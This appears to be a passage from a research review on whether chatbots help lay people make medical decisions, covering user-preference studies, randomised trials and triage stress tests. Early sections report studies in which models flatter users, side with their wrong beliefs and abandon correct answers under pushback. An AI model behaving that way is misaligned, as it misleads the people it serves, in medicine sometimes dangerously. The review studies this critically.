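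Participants rated replies that agreed with them about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the agreeing model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. The agreeing replies left them 1 to 2 points more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and less willing to apologise or make amends. Warm wording had no significant effect on perceived quality or on any of these judgements, so the higher ratings came from the agreement. Some participants described the agreeing models as "objective" or "fair".

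Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy against Reddit users' verdicts, a weaker standard than a medical reference answer. They also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap may therefore come from a dislike of criticism rather than a particular preference for agreement.

Users can give an answer a lower rating because it came from AI and still follow it. In a third experiment, 801 participants saw identical replies labelled as written by a person or by AI. They gave the replies labelled as AI lower scores for quality and trust, but agreement changed their view of the conflict just as much under either label. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for labels that warn about sycophancy.

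Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated the comparison with the 2026 model GPT-5.4-mini. They made four versions by giving it different instructions, and ran each on standard tests, including one in which a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed three contested policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. The table's last two columns show how many points higher, on five-point scales, people rated each version than the one instructed to put accuracy first.

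| Instructions to the model | General knowledge | Correct after pushback | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | Reference | Reference |
| None | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Be supportive, criticise gently | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Agree and validate | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

All four versions had about the same knowledge, but they differed enormously in how often they stuck with a correct answer under pressure. People gave the lowest ratings to the version that did so most, even though it was instructed to be respectful. They also trusted it 0.52 points less than the version without special instructions. Making the model even more agreeable than that version didn't raise ratings further, probably because it already sided with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time in the tests.

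Ratings and accuracy came from different tasks, so participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers, and the policy questions had no right answers. The instructions also changed tone and agreement together. One result suggests that the low-rated version was useful. People became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary model, and people seeking advice often need a little doubt. In a separate study, 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written. Grades from another AI model showed no detectable difference in the quality of the final emails.

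Flattery can also lower trust. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either moved towards their opinion or kept a balanced view, and either complimented them or stayed neutral in tone. Agreement raised trust when the tone was neutral but lowered it when the chatbot also complimented people, because they found the combination inauthentic. If this explanation is right, a chatbot would mislead users most by agreeing with them while sounding like an impartial expert.

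People also seem less forgiving when a model wrongly agrees with them about a fact. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) describes an experiment with 100 people in which those who used a model that went along with factual errors relied on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less afterwards. Factual errors are easier to catch than bad judgement about a quarrel because people can look up the facts. They can also look up the answers to most medical questions, but may not try if they are frightened.

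The evidence that friendly wording alone raises ratings is weaker. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested it using a fictional city that had to set a budget for the risks of a new flood barrier. The 407 participants read the experts' recommendation and then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued against it. The assistant gave everyone the same arguments, but for some people it added greetings, praise and emojis. The friendly wording on its own made the assistant less persuasive and did not detectably change people's decisions. In every group, most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, so a plain, fluent argument was enough to change their minds.

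Ibrahim and colleagues found that it is difficult for a developer to add warmth without changing the content, contrary to the assumption behind these experiments. They took 3,667 chatbot replies, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts, and trained five models on the result. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, all released in 2024. After training, error rates rose on every set of questions, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on medical questions.

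The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Training on the same replies in a cold, concise style did little harm and sometimes reduced errors, so training in general was not the cause. All but the smallest of the warm models did about as well as before on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics. The warm models gave shorter answers, but errors were still up 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

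The warm models did worst compared with the original models on the kinds of messages that worried people send. The gap was 6.8 points when users expressed no emotion and stated no wrong belief, 11.9 points when they mentioned that they were sad, and 12.1 points when they stated a wrong belief along with an emotion. Ruth might well write that she is frightened and thinks it is only a migraine, and a model trained to be warm would be more likely to agree with her.

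Ibrahim and colleagues tested models rather than users. They found that people perceived the answers as warmer, but did not measure whether people preferred them. Instructing a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than retraining it. Developers may be able to train for both warmth and accuracy, for example on replies from skilled therapists who disagree kindly, but the researchers did not test this.

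## Do people who use a chatbot make better medical decisions?

In the randomised experiments with published results, people who used a general-purpose chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people who relied on a search engine or their own judgement. The chatbots often had enough medical knowledge to support better choices. Most of these chatbots date from 2024, though. The only people who clearly got better at choosing care used a different kind of software.

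### The Oxford experiment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the most thorough of these experiments, the one in which a volunteer described a "terrible headache" and GPT-4o recommended rest in a dark room. Three doctors wrote ten cases of illness and revised them until they agreed whether the best choice for each was self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider. The cases included gallstones, pneumonia, a common cold and a bleed around the brain, and each contained irrelevant details, as a real patient's story would.

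Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults worked through one or two cases each, imagining the illness was their own. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: GPT-4o, Llama 3 (a model that anyone can download) or Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before answering). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home. For most, this was a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Everyone then chose what care to seek, if any, and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

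Bean and colleagues also gave each model the full text of the cases and asked it the same two questions.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right disposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of the three | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Significantly more than the chatbot users | No significant difference from the chatbot users |

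The controls' odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users named one, then about 47% of the controls did. The controls were also more likely to name one of the more serious conditions on the doctors' lists.

Across all four groups, 43% of responses gave the right disposition, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. All the groups tended to choose less urgent care than the case needed. With 600 responses per group, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of five percentage points in either direction. The results therefore make a large benefit from these chatbots unlikely, but they don't rule out a small benefit or a small harm.

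Bean and colleagues write on their website that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". Their data support this for naming the condition but not for choosing care, where the groups were about equal. The choice of care usually matters more for safety. Ruth doesn't need to know that she may have a bleed around the brain as long as she calls an ambulance.

The reasons for the poor results also differed between the two questions. Given the whole case, the models named a relevant condition nearly every time, but most of their users did not. Bean and colleagues trace this to the conversations, in which people left out symptoms or passed over correct suggestions. On dispositions, the models' advice was often wrong. A participant who gave Llama 3 the complete case and copied its answer would have been right 49% of the time, not much more often than participants were. GPT-4o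 was right 65% of the time, but its users also did no better than the controls.

### Did people prefer the tool that helped them more?

After the cases, participants said whether they would recommend language models to friends and family. The GPT-4o group was more likely than the control group to recommend them for medical purposes, but the Llama 3 and Command R+ groups were not. The GPT-4o group still chose the right care no more often than the control group and was worse at naming the condition.

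Participants did not know which model they were using, so GPT-4o's fame can't explain why its users liked it. They may have noticed a real difference in quality, since GPT-4o gave the best advice on dispositions when it had the full case. If so, their ratings reflected the quality of the model but not how much it helped them. These comparisons are between groups, so they don't show whether the individuals keenest to recommend the chatbot made worse decisions than the rest.

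Participants' confidence was a better guide, since they tended to be more confident in their choice of care when it was right. The control group was more confident than the Command R+ group and about as confident as the other two groups. People therefore had some sense of whether their own decision was sound, which is different from knowing whether the chatbot was good.

In an Australian experiment, ratings were instead higher for the search engine. Simmich, Ross and Russell (2025), in *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation*, randomly assigned 97 adults in Queensland to Google or to Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web, and collected data between November 2024 and January 2025. The tasks involved finding health services rather than judging symptoms. One case concerned Hamid, who uses a wheelchair after a car accident and needs help with the cost of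 travelling to look for work. Participants had to list the eligibility criteria for a mobility allowance and find a phone number he could call, given that he struggles with English.

Average accuracy was 68.2% with Copilot and 65.9% with Google. Copilot's users clearly did better on two of the eight tasks. 84% of them correctly named the service that handles applications for aged care, compared with 58% of Google's users. They listed 4.67 of the six criteria for the mobility allowance on average, compared with 3.43. They did somewhat worse on phone numbers and addresses, although those differences could be due to chance. For example, 64% of them found a correct phone number for Hamid, compared with 79% of Google's users.

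Copilot's users were nevertheless less willing to adopt their tool than Google's users were, by 0.87 points on a nine-point scale. They also rated its effect on their quality of life 1.05 points lower and the effort of learning it about a point higher. The two groups rated the value of their tools almost equally. The accuracy scores probably favored Copilot, because the researchers gave points for correct information and took none away for errors. Copilot's users wrote much longer answers (a median of 158 characters against 65), perhaps because they could copy its text.

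In both experiments, people made about equally good choices overall with the chatbot and with the alternative. But GPT-4o's users viewed chatbots more favourably afterwards than the controls did, while Copilot's users rated their tool less favourably than Google's users rated theirs. Anyone who saw only the ratings would have concluded that the chatbot improved choices in one experiment and made them worse in the other.

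The Queensland participants also did better than Copilot by itself. When Simmich and colleagues pasted the cases into Copilot two months earlier, it scored 58.2%, ten points below its later users. The researchers ran each case only three times, and Copilot may have improved in the meantime. But people may also have checked the websites Copilot cited, as the researchers suggest, though this is easier to do for a phone number than for a diagnosis.

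### A tool that improved decisions

Software can improve lay people's decisions about care. In a German experiment in March 2024, 600 people without medical training each read one of 27 cases that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and looking after themselves. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada and chose again. Ada is a symptom checker, a program that asks set questions about symptoms and suggests possible causes and a level of care. The researchers picked it because it was one of the most accurate in earlier tests.

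Ada's advice raised decision accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT, accuracy was 54.8% before the advice and 54.2% after it.

The difference came mainly from minor complaints. Before any advice, only 13.1% of participants in the Ada group and 16.3% in the ChatGPT group recognised when a case needed no doctor. After the advice, the share rose to 36.9% with Ada and fell to 8.1% with ChatGPT. Of the participants who changed their minds after reading ChatGPT's advice, 39 chose more urgent care and 11 chose less urgent care.

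In the Oxford experiment, by contrast, people were not cautious enough. The choice of cases probably explains much of the difference. Several of the ten cases written by the Oxford doctors were serious illnesses, while most of the German cases were ordinary complaints that people look up online. A chatbot that always errs towards advising people to see a doctor would help in the Oxford cases but do harm, or at least waste appointments, in the German ones. An accuracy figure from either set is therefore a poor guide to how the same chatbot would perform with a different mix of patients.

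The German participants saw results from ChatGPT or Ada for cases that the researchers had entered. ChatGPT's failure to help therefore cannot be due to users leaving out symptoms. Ada's benefit may be smaller in real use, when people have to answer its questions themselves.

Some evidence suggests that symptom checkers also help actual patients. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises research by Cotte and colleagues on what patients intended to do, and the care they received, after using an AI symptom-assessment platform. The platform reduced patients' uncertainty and led them to use health services more appropriately. But it was built only to assess symptoms, so the result doesn't carry over to general chatbots.

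### Would newer models do better?

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* appeared in Nature Medicine in February 2026, sixteen months after the last participant had finished, and newer models were available by then. Bean and colleagues think these would probably score higher on medical tests, but consider it unclear whether people would make better decisions with them.

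Llama 3 named a relevant condition in 99.2% of cases when given the full text of the case, so more medical knowledge could hardly have helped its users name the condition. To help them more, a newer model would have to be better at getting the facts from users and making its main point clear. Newer models may well be better at both, but a test that gives the model the complete case can't show whether they are.

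The objection is stronger for choosing care, since the 2024 models were wrong in nearly half of the cases even with all the facts. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 OpenAI models on 45 real patients' cases, ten times each, between January 2025 and January 2026. Accuracy did not improve overall with newer releases. An older and smaller model, o1-mini, was the most accurate at 74%. The reasoning version of GPT-5.2, among the newest tested, was wrong 217 times out of 450, and in 216 of those it advised more urgent care than necessary.

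That gives GPT-5.2 an accuracy of about 52%, roughly what the German participants achieved before they had any help. The comparison is rough because the cases and participants differed. People with minor complaints who follow the advice of such a cautious model will often see a doctor unnecessarily. The low score may reflect a deliberate choice by OpenAI, because sending a healthy person to a doctor is usually less harmful than telling a sick one to stay at home. Kopka and colleagues included only two emergencies, too few to show how safe the models are.

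*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers varied the circumstances of 60 cases written by clinicians and collected 960 answers. Emergencies were the weak point. ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of them, including some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days.

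No patients took part in that test either. Advisory Board (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the test did not reflect how people typically use the service, which is meant to let them ask follow-up questions and add context. The reply has some merit, because the researchers made the model choose one of four lettered options and did not let it ask questions. In a partial replication with 17 scenarios and five other models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, triage was 6.4 percentage points more accurate when the messages read like a patient's than when they read like an exam. But researchers wrote those messages too, and real people may leave out more. John Mafi, a primary care physician at UCLA Health, told Advisory Board that a service like this needs a controlled trial before its release.

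In OpenAI's own comparison, a panel of physicians preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to those of other physicians. This is probably the best sign that the advice itself has improved, but the comparison did not measure what users decided after reading the answers.

Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is by far the largest trial with lay users, with 6,360 adults enrolled. It ran from April to July 2025, according to the registry record reproduced in Syfrah (2025). Each participant read one of 48 cases, listed up to three possible causes, and chose among immediate care, a doctor within a day, a doctor within a week, and care at home. They then used either a DeepSeek model (v3 or r1) or a search engine, and answered again. For comparison, the researchers also gave the cases to 33 experienced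 physicians and to four models working alone.

The record contains no results, and the researchers do not appear to have published any elsewhere. Two features of the trial could make any later results less reliable. The researchers excluded people who finished too quickly, but the cut-off was 360 seconds in the DeepSeek group and 180 seconds in the search group. Chatting may simply take longer, but the rule could also leave the DeepSeek group with more careful participants. They also registered the trial in November 2025, more than four months after it ended, which was too late for registration to guard against picking whichever measures turned out well.

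In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) had 261 lay users search the web to answer one medical question, such as whether traction helps low back pain. One group had ordinary search results. Another also had an AI summary above the results, which the researchers had set up to be wrong whenever someone asked the medical question directly. A third group had the same summary plus a chatbot, built on Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Flash, that coached people in checking sources but would not answer the question.

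The coaching did not significantly improve people's answers, partly because chatting took time away from reading the search results. Some participants also wanted a quick answer rather than more questions. This is evidence about one way of protecting people from bad advice, and it doesn't show how people would do with a chatbot that tries to answer correctly.

| Participants | Data collected | Chatbot | Comparison | Effect on decisions or answers |
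|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 in Germany | March 2024 | ChatGPT | Own choice before advice; Ada | None with ChatGPT, 11 points better with Ada |
| 1,298 in the UK | August to October 2024 | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Usual sources, mostly search | No clear difference in choice of care, worse at naming conditions |
| 97 in Queensland | November 2024 to January 2025 | Microsoft Copilot | Google | Better on two of eight tasks |
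| 6,360 in China | April to July 2025 | DeepSeek v3 or r1 | Search engines | No results in the registry record |
| 261 recruited online | Published 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a coach | Search with and without a wrong AI summary | No significant improvement |

Nobody in these five experiments used GPT-5 or a later OpenAI model, ChatGPT Health, any version of Claude, or Gemini 3. Other researchers may have run trials with these models. But Kopka and colleagues' tests and the ChatGPT Health test evaluated the models without users, so they don't show whether people make better decisions with them.

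### Written cases, small payments and search engines

Volunteers know only what a written case tells them. Ruth could say whether her neck is stiff even if nobody had written it down, so a chatbot that asks good questions might help her more than it would help a volunteer. She might also panic and type less. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The controls in the Oxford experiment also worked from written cases, so using them would hide a benefit only if having the illness themselves helps chatbot users more than it helps people who search.

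Studies of people with their own symptoms seldom measure whether those people made the right decisions. Only 10 of the 286 studies Wang and colleagues reviewed covered symptom assessment and self-care, and most of the evidence in those 10 was people's own reports of how they used chatbots and what they thought of them. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions on a public symptom website in 2025, where visitors chose between a questionnaire and a language model and could then say what care they planned to seek. Because visitors chose the tool themselves, any difference in their plans may come from differences between the people who chose each one. In a clinic, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients, but there was no comparison group (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026).

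Low pay is a smaller concern. The Oxford participants received £2.25 each, and the German ones €0.53 plus €0.06 for a correct final choice. People paid this little may rush, and rushing probably does more harm to a chatbot conversation than to a look at the NHS website, where the information is already complete. That could explain part of the Oxford controls' advantage in naming conditions. It doesn't explain the German result well, because those participants only had to read one prepared answer, and those who read Ada's answer improved for the same pay.

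The choice of control group matters more, because it changes what the results mean. Bean and colleagues found that chatbots were no better than people's usual sources, but the usual source was often the NHS website, which is free and written for patients. A chatbot that only matches that website could still help someone who can't read its language or whose country has no equivalent. The German experiment used an easier standard, people's own unaided judgement, and found that ChatGPT did not improve on it.

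Search engines have also changed since 2024. AI summaries above the results were still in limited use when Bean and colleagues collected their data. Google introduced them in Australia in October 2024, a month before the Queensland experiment began, so Simmich and colleagues had to ask participants to search in a private window, where the summaries would not appear. In the Chinese trial, the search group could not use a chatbot but could use Google, Bing or Baidu. If those search engines showed AI summaries, part of the control group was also taking advice from AI.

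## Where do conversations with medical chatbots go wrong?

Bean and colleagues analysed the transcripts from the Oxford experiment and showed roughly how much useful information was lost at each of two points, before and after the model replied.

### From the symptoms to the final answer

The table shows how often the model named a relevant condition when given the full written case, how often it did so when talking to a participant, and how often participants named one in their answers afterwards.

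| | Model given the whole case | Model in conversation | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

With GPT-4o, the rate of identifying a relevant condition fell 29 percentage points between the written case and the conversation, and at least 31 more between the conversation and the participant's answer. The second drop was larger for all three models, so a chatbot that drew out every symptom would probably still leave much of the problem unsolved. The middle column also uses a lenient standard, counting a relevant condition even if it appeared once in a list of wrong ones.

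Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones case never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. With only 30 conversations, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. Still, the pattern is consistent with the models scoring 18 to 32 points lower when they had to rely on users.

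The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply gave a British participant part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at choosing among the models' suggestions. Two participants treated the model like a person when explaining their choice, one of them saying that it "seemed pretty confident". Users could sometimes catch an error, as when one participant steered the conversation back to the right conclusion after Llama 3 misinterpreted the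 symptoms of a kidney stone.

### Two messages about the same haemorrhage

In one Oxford case, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. He has a bleed around the brain and needs an ambulance. Two participants described the case to GPT-4o in very similar messages, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

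Bean and colleagues present this pair of messages as an extreme example of inconsistency. But only the participant who got the right advice had written that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic sign of this kind of bleed, which is a reason for GPT-4o's advice to differ.

Its advice to rest was still dangerous. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which needs urgent treatment however gradually the pain began. GPT-4o could also have asked how quickly the headache started. The participant had that fact in the written case but presumably did not know that it mattered, and a question would have brought it out. (Language models can also answer the same message differently on different occasions, so chance may explain some of the contrast.)

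### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers commonly test medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams, and MedQA is the most widely used set. Bean and colleagues took 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions relevant to their ten cases. For each case, they compared each model's score on the related questions with the decisions of the people who had used that model.

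The models usually passed on the exam questions, where the pass mark was about 60%. Their exam scores were higher than the participants' scores in 26 of 30 comparisons for choosing care and in all 30 for naming a condition. In several comparisons, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. Exam scores were also of little use for predicting which cases users would find hard.

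The mismatch between MedQA scores and users' scores is unsurprising, since the writer of an exam question has already chosen the relevant facts and put them in medical language. The question states that a headache was sudden, for example, and no user has to understand the model's answer. Some of the mismatch may be statistical noise, because MedQA had only six questions on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain. With six questions, one more right answer raises the score by 17 percentage points. But small samples can't explain why exam scores were higher than users' scores in almost every comparison.

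Simulated patients can test a chatbot in conversation, but they did much better than real participants when Bean and colleagues tried them. GPT-4o was instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge and to use everyday words. It consulted each of the three models ten times on every case, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with under 44.2% and under 34.5% for the real participants.

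The researchers also tested whether simulated patients' scores on each case predicted real users' scores, by fitting a straight line through the ten cases for each model. A slope of 1 would mean that real users scored ten points higher on cases where simulated patients did, and a slope of 0 would mean that the simulated scores did not help predict the real ones.

| Model consulted | Slope for choice of care | Slope for naming a condition |
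|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulation was useless for predicting how well real users would name a condition. The slopes for choice of care are harder to interpret. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and case, the simulated patients were right either every time or never, whereas real people varied. If real users' scores ran from, say, 20% on the hardest case to 70% on the easiest, while simulated scores ran from 0% to 100%, the slope could not exceed about 0.5 even if both groups found the same cases hard. The simulation may therefore have ranked cases by difficulty better than a slope of 0.33 suggests, but it was still misleading about how well people would do.

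Simulated patients probably do too well because they are unusually cooperative. *VeriSim* (2026) describes a common "Idealized Patient" assumption, under which the simulated patient gives an accurate, coherent and complete history as soon as the model asks. In customer service, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, which gave all the relevant information at the start and never became properly frustrated. A language model playing a patient also reads all of a long reply, which people often don't.

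### The stress test of ChatGPT Health

The Oxford conversations date from 2024. The best-known test of a newer product, in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, involved no users. Ramaswamy and colleagues, at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York, collected the 960 answers over three days in January 2026. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as blood test results, and varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care such as a lack of insurance, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. Three doctors set the right level of care for each on a four-step scale, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

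The 52% figure comes from 33 failures in 64 answers. The answers covered only four written cases and two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, and 28 of the failures involved asthma. In one asthma case, a 36-year-old man was still wheezing after using his inhaler four times, and a test showed slightly raised carbon dioxide in his blood. ChatGPT Health identified this as an early sign that he was not breathing well enough, but then noted that he could still speak in full sentences and usually recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

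By contrast, ChatGPT Health never advised too little care in 128 answers about stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta. It therefore seems to underestimate mainly emergencies that are still developing, though the evidence for this comes from only two illnesses. It also advised more care than necessary in 65% of answers about patients who could have stayed at home. In those cases it usually recommended an ordinary appointment and never the emergency department.

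Remarks from friends and relatives had a narrower effect than the headline statistic suggests. In cases where the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels of care, 13.3% of answers shifted when the prompt included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", compared with 3.3% without one. Ramaswamy and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 11.7, from a statistical model that allows for repeated use of the same cases. The remarks included false alarms as well as false reassurance, and just over half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care. Nearly all the answers that shifted after a remark stayed within the range the doctors accepted. In cases with a single right answer, the remarks had no significant effect.

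The service's crisis banner, which links to an American suicide helpline, appeared inconsistently. For one patient with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, it appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms, but in none of 16 when the same message also included normal test results.

Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes OpenAI's position that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that people with emergencies will use it anyway, so in practice it functions as a triage service. That seems right, which is why it matters how they questioned ChatGPT Health.

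### How much of the failure came from the prompt?

The Mount Sinai prompt made ChatGPT Health pick one of four letters, barred it from asking questions, and told it to rely only on the message and state its confidence. In March 2026, researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney argued that this exam-style format, not the models' ability, drove the failures. They have since retreated from part of that claim in a revised version, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which added "not only" to the title.

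In the researchers' original evidence, GPT-5.2 received the same asthma case 25 times in each of two formats. It recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to choose a lettered answer and 25 times when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. But the researchers had written the case themselves, with help from AI.

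For the revision, the researchers ran the 60 original Mount Sinai cases through six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They tested four formats, and a doctor checked that the rewritten patient messages kept the facts. Two AI judges converted prose answers to the four-step scale.

| Message and answer | Correct on all 60 cases | Under-triage on the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
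| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, answer as a letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free answers did slightly worse overall, the opposite of the March result. They did much worse on the emergency cases, but the failures were mild. Every free answer that counted as under-triage advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the judges had to classify as "within 24 to 48 hours" because the scale has no step between that and the emergency department. A doctor reviewed a sample of 23 answers, chosen to include difficult ones, and rated 20 as safe. The doctor also disagreed that an emergency department was the only defensible choice for the asthma patient whose message gave no test results.

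The 52% figure is not a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use, because it depends on four cases, a disputed standard for asthma, and a scale that treats "today" and "tomorrow" alike. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues do not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. They could not test it because OpenAI did not offer it in their region, and the symptoms-only asthma case went badly in every format, even with six other models. Ramaswamy and colleagues did find a specific weakness in the product, but how much it affects real patients is unknown.

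Tests of other models and illnesses have found lower rates of under-triage. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers questions about breathing problems, each model gave 50 answers to high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots under-triaged in 23 of 415 answers to emergencies (5.5%, confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In such answers, they often identified severe deterioration but recommended less urgent care because the patient was not actively suicidal or violent, which resembles the reasoning about the man with asthma who could still speak.

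When chatbots answer in prose, users may miss the conditions attached to the advice. About 60% of the free-form answers in the Macquarie test made the advice conditional, for example by telling a patient to check their blood sugar and go to the emergency department if it was high. A doctor who reads the whole answer can fairly call that safe. But the Oxford participants often failed to pick up even the name of a medical condition, so some of them would probably miss an "if" several paragraphs into an answer. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on the Oxford and Mount Sinai studies, the hospital physician Ranji concludes that patients should not use public chatbots for triage at all. The Oxford data don't quite support that, since people without a chatbot chose the right care no more often than people with one.

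### Asking questions before giving advice

Doctors get much of their information by asking for it. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites that result to argue that most tests of chatbots begin after the hard part, which is turning a person's often vague or mistaken idea of what is wrong into a question that medicine can answer. The paper calls the distance between that idea and an answerable question the preformulation gap.

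Their opening example is a patient who writes only that they are throwing up and may have food poisoning. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant replied with advice on fluids and bland food, a list of warning signs and, at the end, four questions, including one about existing medical conditions. In the test version of this case, the patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, so the vomiting may be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis. A patient who stopped reading after the food advice would not see the question about medical conditions, and so would not mention the diabetes.

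Hua and colleagues wrote four such cases and ran each once through three models (OpenAI's current chat model, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6). In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the message was "chest hurt", all three models' replies began with emergency warning signs and included questions. Replies to harmless-sounding openings often included questions too, but nearly all of them also gave home-care advice. If Ruth wrote that she probably had a migraine, she could also get home-care advice before answering any questions.

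The researchers then added a general instruction to ask first about whatever would most change the urgency, correct unsafe plans, recommend a level of care, and give the patient a summary to read to a clinician. With it, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before asking. Ten of the 12 conversations included a summary, compared with none before. The instruction made little difference to whether models corrected unsafe plans, because they already did so in 8 of 9 cases. (In the ninth, the patient planned "to drink and sleep", and the OpenAI model took this to mean water.)

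Models that asked questions sooner did not necessarily ask the right ones. In separate conversations, a simulated patient revealed information only if the model asked for it. Before the script revealed that the patient had skipped insulin, the diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and none of three with it. After that, every model treated the case as urgent, so the models had the medical knowledge but had not asked for the fact they needed to apply it. The test covered only four cases, with single runs and an AI playing the patient, so it shows that models can miss such facts but not how often they do.

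Models also differ in what they ask. In *ELICITED* (2026), language models acted as triage clinicians, and about 12% to 22% of their questions, depending on the model, were about the details of a symptom. The advice in the two haemorrhage conversations depended on such details.

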